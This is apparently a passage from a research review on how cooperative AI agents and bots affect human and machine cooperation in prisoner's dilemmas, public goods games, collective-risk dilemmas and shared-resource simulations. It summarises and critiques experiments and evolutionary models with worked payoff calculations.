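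Without chat, participants defected in half of all rounds, even though their partner was ready to cooperate and would punish defection, and the game was likely enough to continue for cooperation to be worthwhile. Joint cooperation rose from 34% to 52% over the seven games, which suggests that many participants learned the chatbot's rule by defecting and being punished. With chat, they could learn the rule in advance. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation was enough because the chatbot did what it had announced and rarely defected first, so cooperation seldom needed repair later.

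Participants who could chat before every round also seemed to reciprocate less strictly with the chatbot than with people. The researchers estimated which simple rule best fitted each person's choices. Among those who played the chatbot, 40% were best described as always cooperating and none as playing tit-for-tat. Among those who played a person, the figures were 15% and 40%. These estimates are fragile, because the rules differ only after someone has defected, and only 16% of rounds with the chatbot came after a defection.

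### Agents that play for profit

The condition (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*) ignores *S*, the payoff for cooperating alone, which matters to anyone unsure how a partner will play. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, tested a stricter threshold that includes it:

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R* + *P* − *S*) ÷ (*T* − *S*)

Suppose a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma thinks their partner is equally likely to always defect or to play grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. If the payoffs are 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector, the player earns more on average by playing grim trigger than by always defecting when the chance of another round is above 0.6. If the player were certain that the partner was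 playing grim trigger, the threshold would be 0.5.

Their 1,847 online participants played ten games without chat. Some faced other people and some faced an algorithm that copied the choices of people in the first group. Others faced an algorithm that had learned, by playing against this imitator, to maximise its own payoff. Participants knew which kind of partner they had. The payoffs were 120, 90, 40 and 0, so the simple threshold was 0.375 and the stricter one 0.583. Leaving out the first three games, participants opened with cooperation at these rates:

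| Chance of another round | Human partner | Imitating algorithm | Profit-maximising algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The imitator responded to cooperation and defection roughly as people did, yet participants were 11 to 23 percentage points less likely to open with cooperation when facing it than when facing a person. People therefore don't treat an agent like a person just because it reciprocates like one, at least when the players don't talk.

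The profit-maximising algorithm always opened with cooperation when the chance of another round was 0.85 and never did at the two lower values, as the stricter threshold predicts. Participants adapted to its refusals, and by the tenth game hardly any still opened with cooperation at the lower values. But at 0.85 they took advantage of its cooperation, averaging 87 points to the algorithm's 56. The two sides' payoffs differ only when one defects while the other cooperates, and then by 120 points, so participants must have exploited the algorithm in at least about a quarter of rounds. It had trained on the choices of people playing other people, which probably left it unprepared for how people treat a machine.

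An agent could also try to protect itself by being tougher than fair. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it can set how likely it is to cooperate after each outcome so that its long-run gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of its partner's. Press and Dyson discovered these strategies and called them extortionate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a multiple of three, a partner who always cooperates gets about 1.9 points per round and the extortioner about 3.7. Always cooperating is the partner's best response, since always defecting would earn it only 1 point per round. But if the partner does always defect, it loses about 0.9 points per round and the extortioner loses about 2.7.

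Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous program. The extortionate programs outscored every one of their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs did, because people held back from full cooperation even though this lowered their own payoffs. So an agent can outscore every partner it meets and still earn less for its principal than a generous agent would.

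This changes if the principal cares about earning more than the other party. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human players who behaved extortionately earned less from the game than generous ones, but a €10 bonus for outscoring their partner made extortion profitable. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In other games, the attempt ends cooperation.

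### Talk, reciprocity or perceived fairness

The two chatbot experiments seem to conflict on whether talking leads to cooperation. Participants who knew they faced a machine agreed to cooperate with GPT-4 in about 80% to 88% of rounds, depending on its persona, and then broke most of those agreements. A single chat with GPT-5.2 was followed by cooperation in 84% of rounds. The most likely reason is that GPT-4's partners moved on after one round, while GPT-5.2's partners usually had to face it again and could lose several rounds of cooperation by breaking an agreement. The experiments also differed in model, country and payoffs, so this explanation is tentative.

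Reciprocity achieved less without conversation. People still often defected against GPT-5.2 without chat and the human-imitating algorithm, even though both responded to their partners' choices. Conversation seems to help because the agent can tell people what it will do, which they have a reason to care about when the agent reciprocates.

Perceived fairness doesn't explain why the fair GPT-4 agents did better than the cooperative ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the cooperative agents as fairer (1.96 against 1.38), more trustworthy and more likeable, but cooperated with them less. They also rated the cooperative agents as less intelligent (−0.10 against 0.50), and perceived intelligence predicted cooperation with machines more strongly than perceived fairness did. Some participants may have seen an agent that never protects itself as easy to fool. In the extortion experiment,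 people did act on fairness, but by punishing a partner that took too much, which doesn't mean they would repay a generous one.

None of these experiments directly tests the theory's central prediction. A direct test would pair some people for many rounds with an agent that always gives, pair others with an agent that gives only as long as they give, and tell both groups which kind they have. The always-giving version of GPT-4 met each participant only once, and in the repeated games every agent could respond to defection.

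## Do cooperative agents spread cooperation in theory?

In theory, agents that always cooperate can convert a whole population, but only if people mostly ignore who earns more. When people follow earnings closely, such agents convert almost nobody and can even destroy cooperation that people had kept up on their own. Agents that respond in kind do better in that case because they make cooperation profitable. These results come from equations and simulations that model people with simple rules.

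### Copying whoever earns more

The models come from evolutionary game theory, which treats strategies much as biology treats inherited traits. Each person has a strategy, such as always defecting, and occasionally replaces it by copying someone else's. Nobody in the models works out a best response.

A typical model repeats the same few steps many thousands of times. Everyone plays and collects a payoff. The program picks one person at random, picks another member of the population for comparison, and lets the first copy the second's strategy with this probability:

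1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

This is the Fermi rule. The AI agents play the games and can be chosen for comparison, but they never copy anyone, so their policy stays fixed.

The intensity of selection, β (beta), sets how much earnings affect copying. If β is 0, a person copies half the time whatever the payoffs. If the other player earned one point more, the chance of copying is 52% when β is 0.1, 73% when β is 1, and over 99% when β is 5. Small values of β are called weak selection and large values strong selection. The chance of copying depends only on β multiplied by the payoff gap, so a β of 10 with gaps of 0.1 gives the same behaviour as a β of 1 with gaps of 1. This makes it risky to compare values of β between studies.

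### Agents that help everyone, and agents that help cooperators

Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, put two kinds of agent into such a population. Each meeting is a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up *c* so that the other player gains a larger benefit *b*. Samaritan agents always cooperate. Discriminatory agents cooperate with people who cooperate and defect against people who defect, and the researchers assume that these agents can always tell who will cooperate.

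Samaritans encourage cooperation by acting as role models. A defector may copy a Samaritan, but Samaritans never copy defectors, so they influence people only toward cooperation. They don't change the incentive to defect. Because they give *b* to cooperators and defectors alike, a cooperator's payoff in a large population is still *c* lower than a defector's.

The size of this push follows from the equation that Booker and colleagues give for a large population. Let *x* be the share of people who cooperate and *α* (alpha) the agents' share of the whole population. A defector who looks for someone to copy finds a cooperator, human or artificial, with probability (1 − *α*)*x* + *α*. The corresponding traffic the other way comes only from human defectors. Because defectors earn *c* more, a cooperator who meets one is exp(*βc*) times as likely to switch as a defector who meets a cooperator. The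 two flows balance when:

(1 − *α*)*x* + *α* = (1 − *α*)*x* × exp(*βc*)

which gives:

*x* = *α* ÷ ((1 − *α*) × (exp(*βc*) − 1))

If the result is 1 or more, everyone ends up cooperating. That happens once the agents' share reaches 1 − exp(−*βc*). With a cost of 1, the figures are:

| β | Samaritan share needed for everyone to cooperate | People who cooperate when 10% of the population are Samaritans |
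|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 63% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 99% | under 0.1% |

(The preprint also prints a shortened formula for the needed share, in which the share falls as β rises. That contradicts the longer formula it comes from, which reduces to the one used here.)

Discriminatory agents affect cooperation only through payoffs. Each one copies what the person facing it does, so it never gives a defector an example of cooperation to follow. But it gives *b* only to cooperators, which makes a cooperator's advantage over a defector *αb* − *c*. In a large population, cooperation therefore takes over if the agents' share, *α*, is above *c* ÷ *b* and dies out if it is below. If the cost is 1, the agents must make up more than a fifth of the population when the benefit is 5, and more than half when it is 2.

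Under weak selection, the Samaritans' role-model effect easily outweighs the small penalty for cooperating, while the rewards from discriminatory agents have little effect. With one agent for every ten people, a benefit of 2 and a β of 0.1, Samaritans get about 95% of people to cooperate, whereas cooperation dies out with discriminatory agents. Under strong selection, people almost never copy a Samaritan because it visibly earns less, but a modest reward from discriminatory agents is enough to get nearly everyone to cooperate. The two kinds of agent need the same share at a β of about 0.7 when the benefit is 2, and at about 0.2 when it is 5.

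Booker and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations for 100 people. In their model, people under weak selection change strategy often, and earnings have little influence on their choices. Their description of weak selection as a "slow-moving" society that resists change is therefore misleading.

The comparison could shift if discriminatory agents misjudge people, or if people treat a machine's example differently from a person's. A discriminatory agent that misjudges people 10% of the time rewards cooperators less and defectors more, which raises the share needed at a benefit of 5 from 20% to 25%. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), reports more cooperation when people who can recognise an AI disregard how well it does. By the preprint's formula, at a β of 1 this would lower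 the Samaritan share needed for full cooperation from 63% to 48%. If people refused to copy machines, Samaritans would have no effect on them.

Samaritans also lose out when they fail to spread cooperation. With β at 1, a benefit of 5 and a population that is 10% Samaritan, each Samaritan loses about 0.2 per meeting on average, while a defector gains about 0.8. The model does not include whoever bears that loss.

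### When people have fixed neighbours

In the calculations so far, anyone can meet anyone. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (Si, He and colleagues, 2024) compares a fully mixed population of 500 with a grid of 100,000, on which each player meets and copies only the eight nearest neighbours. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0. A single number, here called *d*, sets both how much a defector gains by exploiting a cooperator and how much the cooperator loses, so the cooperator gets −*d*. The bots cooperate 90% of the time, except in the simplest version, where 90% of them always cooperate and the rest always defect.

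In the mixed population, bots raised human cooperation under weak selection but could not prevent defection once selection became strong enough. On the grid, bots also raised human cooperation under weak selection, but they lowered it under strong selection.

The damage occurred where people could sustain cooperation without bots. On a grid, cooperators can survive by forming clusters. A cooperator inside a cluster receives benefits from eight neighbours, while defectors who spread along its edge soon end up next to one another and gain little. In the simulations, such clusters sustained cooperation without any bots when *d* was below about 0.13, which corresponds to a benefit almost nine times the cost.

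Bots interfere with this because they keep cooperating however little they earn, so a defector surrounded by bots always has partners to exploit. When *d* is 0.1, a person whose neighbours are four bots that always cooperate and four defectors earns 4.4 points by defecting and 3.6 by cooperating. At the strength that Si and colleagues mostly used (β = 10), someone comparing these two payoffs would copy the defector more than 99.9% of the time. In their simulations where half the population were bots, the bots earned least, people who cooperated somewhat more, and people who defected most. When *d* was above 0.13, where clusters could not survive anyway, the bots helped slightly, but human cooperation stayed below 10% even when half the players were bots.

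In the third version, the result reversed, and bots raised cooperation on the grid even under strong selection. In one of the first two versions, players always cooperate or always defect. In the other, they receive the average payoff for their probability of cooperating. In the third, each player draws a move from its probability and receives the payoff for that move. A bot with a 90% chance of cooperating sometimes defects, and can earn more that round than the defectors around it. Its neighbours then copy its 90% probability, although the high payoff came from a defection. Over time, people divided into near-constant cooperators and pure defectors.

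Si and colleagues conclude that some randomness in the bots' behaviour can help and that perfectly cooperative bots aren't always best. However, this result depends on imitators copying a bot's underlying tendency to cooperate, which real people couldn't see. A person who saw a bot defect and profit would be more likely to copy the defection.

Booker and colleagues also tried grids, as well as networks in which a few members have very many connections, and concluded that the network made little difference. The harm that Si and colleagues found arose in a different dilemma. On their networks, Booker and colleagues set the benefit at 2 and the cost at 1, which equals a *d* of 1. Clusters of cooperators could not survive at that level, so there was no existing cooperation for the agents to destroy. Agents are more likely to do harm in a community that already cooperates than in one that doesn't.

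### Three policies for a public good

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) asked what rule a government should set for agents that share a public good with people. Christoph Adami led the work at Michigan State University, which reports in *Can AI make society less selfish?* that it has since been published in *npj Complexity*.

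Their simulation has 1,024 players, each with some probability of contributing. Players take turns as the central member of a group of five, in which agents replace some of the other four. Only the central player scores. High scorers leave more copies of themselves in the next generation, and each player has a 1% chance of getting a new random probability of contributing. The researchers ran the simulation for 10,000 generations, 100 times for each setting, to find the lowest multiplier at which players came to contribute. In theory, that multiplier is 5 without agents, the same as the group size.

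The first policy made every agent contribute. People's behaviour didn't change, and the lowest multiplier at which they would contribute stayed at 5. As in the earlier five-player example, a unit put into the pot returns *m* ÷ *n* to the giver, or 0.6 with a multiplier of 3, whatever the others do. The agents' contributions therefore make everyone richer but don't reduce what a person loses by contributing.

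In Hintze and Adami's second policy, players controlled the agents. Each player had a second evolving number, which set how often the agents around that player contributed. The players soon had all the agents contributing, but kept their own money when the multiplier was below 5. They were as willing to contribute themselves as they were without agents, although The Brighter Side of News, in *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, describes this policy as having backfired.

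In this set-up, players programmed the agents they would meet, and those agents contributed from their own resources. It therefore doesn't describe someone choosing how their own assistant behaves. Hintze and Adami compare it to a driver who could make self-driving cars wait at an on-ramp. If agents' contributions came from their owners' resources, the same selfish reasoning would lead owners to program agents that give nothing, though users may choose differently in practice.

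Under the third policy, agents copied the central player. A person who contributes then brings in other contributions as well. If one of the four other members is a mimic, a unit from the person adds two units to the pot and returns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than it cost. In general, contributing pays if:

*m* ≥ *n* ÷ (1 + number of mimics)

| Mimics among the four other members | Return on one unit with a multiplier of 3 | Lowest multiplier at which contributing pays |
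|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1 |

The simulations matched this formula closely. Mimicry also requires little sacrifice from the agent's owner. The mimic contributes only when the person does, so with one mimic and a multiplier of 3, the owner, like the person, contributes 1 and gets back 1.2.

A single mimic can't copy everyone at once, though. In the simulation, all the agents copy whichever player is central at that moment, and only that player's score counts. If a real group has four people and one agent that copies one of them at random, each unit a person contributes leads the agent to add only a quarter of a unit on average. With a multiplier of 3, the return is 0.75 per unit, so a person loses by contributing. Under this more realistic rule, the return is the multiplier divided by the number of people in the group,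 so the multiplier would have to be at least 4, instead of 2.5, for a contributor to break even. Mimicry is most powerful where agents greatly outnumber people, or where an agent deals with one person at a time.

An agent must also predict what the person will do. In *Can an AI agent make you play nice?* (2024), his own account of the study, Adami likens the mimic to tit-for-tat and points out that people don't wear signs showing whether they cooperate. With one mimic, one person at a time and a multiplier of 3, a person still gains by contributing if the mimic mispredicts them up to one time in six.

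Mimicry can also leave a group worse off than if the agent always contributed. With a multiplier of 2 and one mimic, a person who contributes one unit gets back only 0.8, so people keep their money and the agent does the same. An agent that always contributed would have turned its one unit into two for the group.

### When the group needs only enough contributors

Many joint efforts succeed only if contributions reach a threshold. A flood barrier half the needed height protects nobody, and adding a metre to a finished one helps little. In *The art of compensation*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) studied agents in a game with such a threshold, the collective-risk dilemma. Each of six players has 1 unit and can give up 0.1 of it. If at least three do, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is some probability, called the risk, that everyone loses everything.

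Unlike in the linear game, an agent's generosity here changes what a person should do. Contributing is worthwhile only if it might bring the group up to the threshold. With a risk of 0.9, a contribution of 0.1 units saves 0.9 units on average if it gets the group there, and is wasted otherwise. An agent's contributions can therefore make a person's help unnecessary or bring an otherwise unreachable target within reach.

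In the model, when the risk was high, people contributed a great deal if the agents did little and far less if the agents did a lot. The researchers call this compensation. Their 2022 preprint of *The art of compensation* also varied the number of contributors the group needed. When it needed only one or three, enough highly cooperative agents discouraged people from contributing. When it needed five out of six, such agents made people contribute more, because the target had become realistic.

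The problem arises with agents that are helpful but not quite reliable. Suppose a group has three people and three agents, the risk is 0.9, and the agents help 80% of the time. In the other 20%, the group succeeds only if all three people have contributed. A person is then better off contributing only if about three quarters of people already do, compared with a third if the agents never help. People can thus end up relying on the agents, and the group then fails whenever the agents do. Terrucha and colleagues found that, in some high-risk settings, groups with fairly cooperative agents reached the threshold less often than groups of people alone.

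The agents' benefit also depends on which all-human group they are compared with. The fair comparison is a team of six people if agents replace people, or the original smaller team if agents join it. Two people can't meet a threshold of three, so adding four agents that sometimes contribute can only help them. Four people facing a high risk can succeed without agents, and adding two cooperative agents at best left their success rate unchanged. At low risk, people had little reason to contribute with or without agents, so adding agents raised the success rate without reducing human contributions much.

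One of the starkest findings, that people never contributed in groups of two people and four agents, seems to be built into the model. According to the paper's payoff formula, the agents in a group either all contribute or all hold back. Four contributing agents meet the threshold without help, and two people can't meet it alone, so what the people do never affects whether the group succeeds. If each agent instead decided separately with a 50% chance of contributing, exactly two would contribute in 37.5% of groups, and one person could then save everyone by making the third contribution. At a risk of 0.9, contributing would be worth about 0.34 units to that person on average, more than three times its cost, so people might well contribute.

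### Why the models disagree

Whether unconditionally cooperative agents spread cooperation depends heavily on whether people can copy them. Booker and colleagues and Hintze and Adami agree that such agents leave the cost of cooperating unchanged. But Hintze and Adami's players inherit strategies only from other players, so they can't copy the agents. The finding that compulsory cooperation doesn't spread in that model is therefore not evidence against Samaritans as role models. The Samaritan result also doesn't show that people would imitate a machine. The experiments in which people exploited cooperative agents don't show whether they would, because they measured only how people treated a machine. Someone who treats a machine worse than a person could still learn from its example, or ignore it.

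The strength of selection, β, matters just as much, and none of these studies estimates it from the behaviour of people around AI agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which models users who copy each other's choice of assistant, sets β at 1 and describes that as moderate. With a cost of 1, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases the share of Samaritans needed for full cooperation from about a tenth of the population to nearly two thirds. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that small fractions of agents with fixed strategies can substantially affect human behaviour. In these models, that is true of unconditional cooperators only when β is near 0.1.

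The names of the agents can obscure differences in assumptions. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models one side offering a share and the other accepting or refusing it. In this model, a "Samaritan" agent on the receiving side accepts only high offers. Refusing a poor offer gives the proposer a reason to be fair, so the agent works partly through payoffs, as a discriminatory agent does.

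Most of these models also consist of single encounters between strangers, so players can't threaten to stop cooperating with a particular partner. A mimic that meets the same person repeatedly could copy that person's last move instead of predicting the next one. This strategy is tit-for-tat, and its success would depend on how likely the two are to meet again.

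## Do cooperative agents change how people act in groups?

A single agent that always contributes has at most a small effect on how much the people around it give. The effect is hard to detect when people see only the group's total. When they can see each neighbour's contribution, one generous neighbour leads them to give more, but two generous neighbours have a smaller effect. A few bots have raised cooperation a lot, but they did it by helping people leave partners who defected.

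### One bot among three people

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) analysed 236 online participants who played ten rounds of a linear public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. Each member received 100 tokens per round and chose how many to put in a shared pot, which grew by half and was split equally among the four. Each contributed token therefore returned 0.375 tokens to its giver and 1.5 to the group as a whole.

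The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The researchers told 114 participants that the fourth player was human and 122 that it was an AI, and told nobody which rule the bot followed. After each round, participants saw the group's total and their own payoff.

Under both labels and all three rules, people started by giving about 40 to 50 tokens and ended at about 30 to 40. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would lower contributions, but at typical contribution levels, participants gave only 0.4 tokens less with an AI-labelled player. A statistical test ruled out a gap of more than 5 tokens in either direction. Almost a fifth of participants doubted what they had been told about their group, but the label still made no significant difference when they were excluded.

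The limit of 5 tokens is uncertain. The researchers didn't preregister it, and their model adjusts for participants' own and others' previous contributions, so it misses any effect the label had already had on those contributions. The model also leaves out the first round, when participants knew nothing about the fourth player except the label. It treats participants as independent, although members of a group reacted to one another. The 246 people who finished the game formed only 82 groups, or about 14 for each combination of label and rule.

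After the group game, participants played a single prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as another member of their group. Slightly more than half cooperated. The rate was about two thirds among people who had played with a conditional cooperator labelled as an AI, and around half in the human-labelled groups, but neither the agent's label nor the rule it followed made a significant difference. People who had given more in the group game cooperated more, and this link was equally strong under both labels. Only about 10% to 20% defected while expecting their partner to cooperate. Playing alongside an AI therefore doesn't seem to have changed the habits people took into the next game.

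### What a group total hides

Suppose each of the three people gives 40 tokens and the bot gives 100. From the total of 220, each person can work out that the other three members gave 180, but they would see the same figure if those members had given 60 each. Even a participant who knows that one member is an AI can't tell whether it gave everything or nothing, so they have no particular act to repay.

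Participants in this game also cannot treat the AI differently from the people in their group. In the two-player experiments, someone who exploited a machine took points from the machine alone. Here, a participant who withholds a token deprives each of the other three members, two of whom are people, of 0.375 tokens. This would be true even if everyone could see what the bot gave. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that having a human majority may matter too, and cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines.

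The bot's generosity may have had a small effect that the main comparison misses. These are the estimates for how much a person gave in a round:

| Comparison | Difference in tokens | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding bot instead of always-giving bot | +1.1 | −4.5 to 6.7 |
| Conditional bot instead of always-giving bot | −2.8 | −8.2 to 2.6 |
| Others gave 10 tokens more in the previous round | +1.4 | 0.4 to 2.4 |
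| The person gave 10 tokens more in the previous round | +2.8 | 2.3 to 3.2 |

The first two rows compare the bots while holding others' previous contributions fixed. Those contributions presumably include the bot's own, so the comparison would leave out the main way a bot could influence people. If the third row refers to the average of the other three members, as the size of the estimates suggests, a bot that gives 100 tokens instead of 0 raises that average by 33. Each person would then give about 4.7 more tokens in the next round, or 3.6 after subtracting the 1.1 in the first row. Contributions were slightly higher in groups with the always-giving bot, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Every group contained a bot, so the experiment doesn't show how these groups compare with groups of people alone.

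### When other members may consult an AI

Kube's experiment, run with Dominik Atella-Suri, had no artificial player. The 161 people in its main comparison had to decide without AI. The researchers told 81 of them that no one in their group could use AI, and told the other 80 that some members might be using it.

Each person played two four-person games, once each. The first was a public goods game with 20 tokens, in which every token contributed paid 0.4 to each member. The second was a weakest-link game. Each member had 20 hours and earned one coin for every hour they held back, plus 1.6 coins for every hour put in by the member who contributed least. If all four put in 20 hours, each earns 32 coins, but if one puts in only 10, that person earns 26 and the others earn 16.

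| Average choice | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the public good (tokens) | 9.53 | 7.39 | 22% |
| Effort in the weakest-link game (hours) | 12.62 | 10.40 | 18% |

(The paper gives 29% and 21% because it calculates each gap as a percentage of the lower figure.) Both falls are about 0.3 standard deviations. The evidence for the fall in contributions is borderline (p = 0.042, one-sided test). The fall in effort surprised the researchers, who had expected AI advice to make people more confident that their group would reach the best outcome.

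In the public goods game, people's predictions of what others would give barely changed, going from 7.79 to 7.28 tokens. Their estimate of what others consider appropriate fell more clearly, from 8.64 to 6.61. In the weakest-link game, people expected less effort from others, 9.41 hours instead of 11.38. This gave them a good reason to put in less themselves, because any effort above the group's minimum is wasted.

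Whether such pessimism is justified depends on the AI. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Fast for advice on the public goods game 100 times each. ChatGPT recommended giving nothing in 95 runs, while Gemini recommended giving everything in 54 runs and nothing in 43.

The fall in contributions equals about 11% of the endowment, twice the 5% limit in Mutzner and colleagues' test. The results could differ because of the number of rounds. People who decide once can rely only on their expectations, while those in a ten-round game soon learn how much their group gives. The situations also differ, since an AI that advises several members could affect more of the group than one artificial player.

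### When people can see who gives

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) arranged 24 players in networks where each shared a public good with five neighbours for ten rounds. Players saw what every neighbour gave. In some games, a computer secretly played four of the positions and gave either everything or nothing in every round.

People with one computer neighbour that gave everything contributed more than people in all-human networks, and people whose computer neighbour gave nothing contributed less. This experiment is the clearest evidence that a generous member can raise others' contributions, because it includes the all-human comparison that the newer experiment lacks.

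People with one fully generous neighbour gave more than people with two, who gave more than people with none. Suri and Watts conclude that too many unconditional cooperators encourage free riding. The financial incentive to free ride can't explain the drop from one generous neighbour to two, because in a linear game it doesn't depend on what others give. People may have felt that the group was getting enough. An evolutionary model by Fu, Chen and Christakis, in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, also predicts the most cooperation at an intermediate share of agents.

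The extra giving didn't spread beyond direct neighbours. People two steps away from the generous pairs gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human networks.

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) found that adding cooperative bots as neighbours did little to stop people's cooperation from declining. Groups of 16 people played for 30 rounds. Cooperating meant paying $0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour $0.10, and everyone could see their neighbours' choices. Without bots, the share of people who cooperated fell from 65.1% to 36.4%. The researchers then gave each person one bot neighbour in addition to about four human ones. Cooperation still declined much as it had without bots, whether the bots always cooperated or played tit-for-tat.

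The two results are compatible if a generous neighbour raises the level of cooperation without changing its downward trend. With only eight groups for each kind of bot, the 2020 experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

### Bots that change people's connections

In other groups, Shirado and Christakis's bots always cooperated and also gave their human neighbours extra chances to change their connections. The results depended on which changes the bots offered:

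| Bots' offer | People cooperating at the start | People cooperating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Make or break a tie with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Make a tie with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Break a tie with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The bots were equally generous in all three cases, so generosity can't explain the differences. By breaking a tie, a cooperator can stop giving to a defector and keep giving to everyone else, which an ordinary public goods game doesn't allow. Cooperators then formed clusters and gradually earned more than defectors. Offering ties to cooperators had the opposite effect, because it also gave defectors new people to exploit. The tie-breaking bots still worked when people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

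A single bot with five connections also raised cooperation in groups of 16. It cut its own ties to defectors and connected to cooperators, then offered its human neighbours the chance to cut their ties to defectors. Once a neighbour was connected only to cooperators, the bot offered to introduce them to another cooperator. These introductions were useful because the bot made them only for people who cooperated, whereas introductions that bots made indiscriminately had done harm.

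*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) reports an earlier experiment with well-placed bots that involved no sacrifice. Each group filled a network of 20 positions, and each player chose one of three colours. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour, and everyone earned more if it succeeded quickly. Nobody could gain by free riding, so this was a coordination problem, not a social dilemma.

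Replacing three people with bots cut the median time to a solution from 232.4 to 103.1 seconds when the bots held the best-connected positions and picked a random colour 10% of the time. Bots that never acted randomly, or did so 30% of the time, made no significant difference. Occasional random moves helped because groups often got stuck with a conflict that no player could fix by changing only their own colour. A random change briefly made things worse but let neighbours find a better arrangement.

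### One giver in a larger group

None of these experiments placed a single giver in groups of different sizes, but Mutzner and colleagues' estimates allow a rough calculation. Suppose the bot gives 100 tokens when a typical member would give 40. In a group with three people, this raises the average contribution of each person's fellow members by 20 tokens. Each person then gives about 2.8 tokens more in the next round, for a total of 8.4. With nine people, the average rises by only 6.7 tokens and each person gives about 0.9 more, but the total is still 8.4.

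If people in larger groups respond to the average in the same way, one giver's effect on each person shrinks as the group grows, but its effect on the total stays about the same. This calculation wouldn't apply to the threshold games described earlier, where a generous agent can make other people's contributions unnecessary.

The agent's principal would recover little of its loss. In the four-member group, giving 60 extra tokens loses the principal 37.5 tokens after it receives its share of the pot. The 8.4 tokens that people add in the next round would return only about 3 to the principal.

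## How do language-model agents share a resource with selfish ones?

In the closest test with current models, a cooperative agent helped sustain a public good while some of its partners contributed almost nothing. The same model could not save a common-pool resource that the others depleted, and it soon stopped trying. Most earlier research doesn't test cooperative agents alongside selfish ones, because every agent in the group is a copy of the same model.

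### Groups of identical agents

In GovSim, a set of simulations that Piatti, Jin and colleagues published in 2024, groups of language-model agents shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. Most groups used it up. Groups did better when the prompt stated what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. Adding a greedy newcomer to an established group made it more likely to use up the resource.

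*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, often contributed less to a shared pool than ordinary models did. The models it tested are now well out of date. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. In every round, each agent could join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without those powers. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o gave 13.7. Among the reasoning models, o1-preview gave 9.2 and o1-mini gave 5.4, and o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time.

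More reasoning didn't always reduce giving, though. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, gave an average of 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort and 12.6 at high, but its payoff fell to about 37 tokens per round. Each agent would have had 40 if nobody had given or punished anything, so these agents must have lost more to punishment than they gained from the pot.

A group can also ruin a resource that its own members need. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each managed one household's electricity. Every household ran short by 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night and could draw on a shared reserve, which refilled fastest when it was half full. Each agent's prompt included the goal of keeping its own supply running throughout the simulation and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve for everyone. When the reserve could refill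 fast enough to meet the four households' needs, it stayed at or near half full. When their needs exceeded the fastest possible refill by 20%, 29 of 30 groups nearly emptied it within 24 rounds.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain why the models drained the reserve. The researchers calculated that users who cared only about their own supply would preserve it if they gave each round 95% of the weight of the previous one, but would drain it much as the models did if they gave each round 90%. The agents may have been short-sighted or misjudged how the reserve refilled. They also couldn't talk to each other or see what the others took. More reasoning effort cut the shortfall by more than three quarters for Gemini but made no clear difference for the other two models.

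*Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested groups of six agents in a collective-risk dilemma. Each agent started with 40 units and gave 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds towards a group target of 120. If the group missed the target, a catastrophe might wipe out its members' remaining units. The groups looked cooperative. Copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each gave about 20 units, an equal share of the target, whether the risk of catastrophe was 10% or 100%.

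Four of the five models also gave when the risk was zero. One of them, Grok 4.20, gave 37 of its 40 units. An agent that gives up units to prevent a catastrophe that cannot happen helps nobody, so it isn't cooperating under the definition used here.

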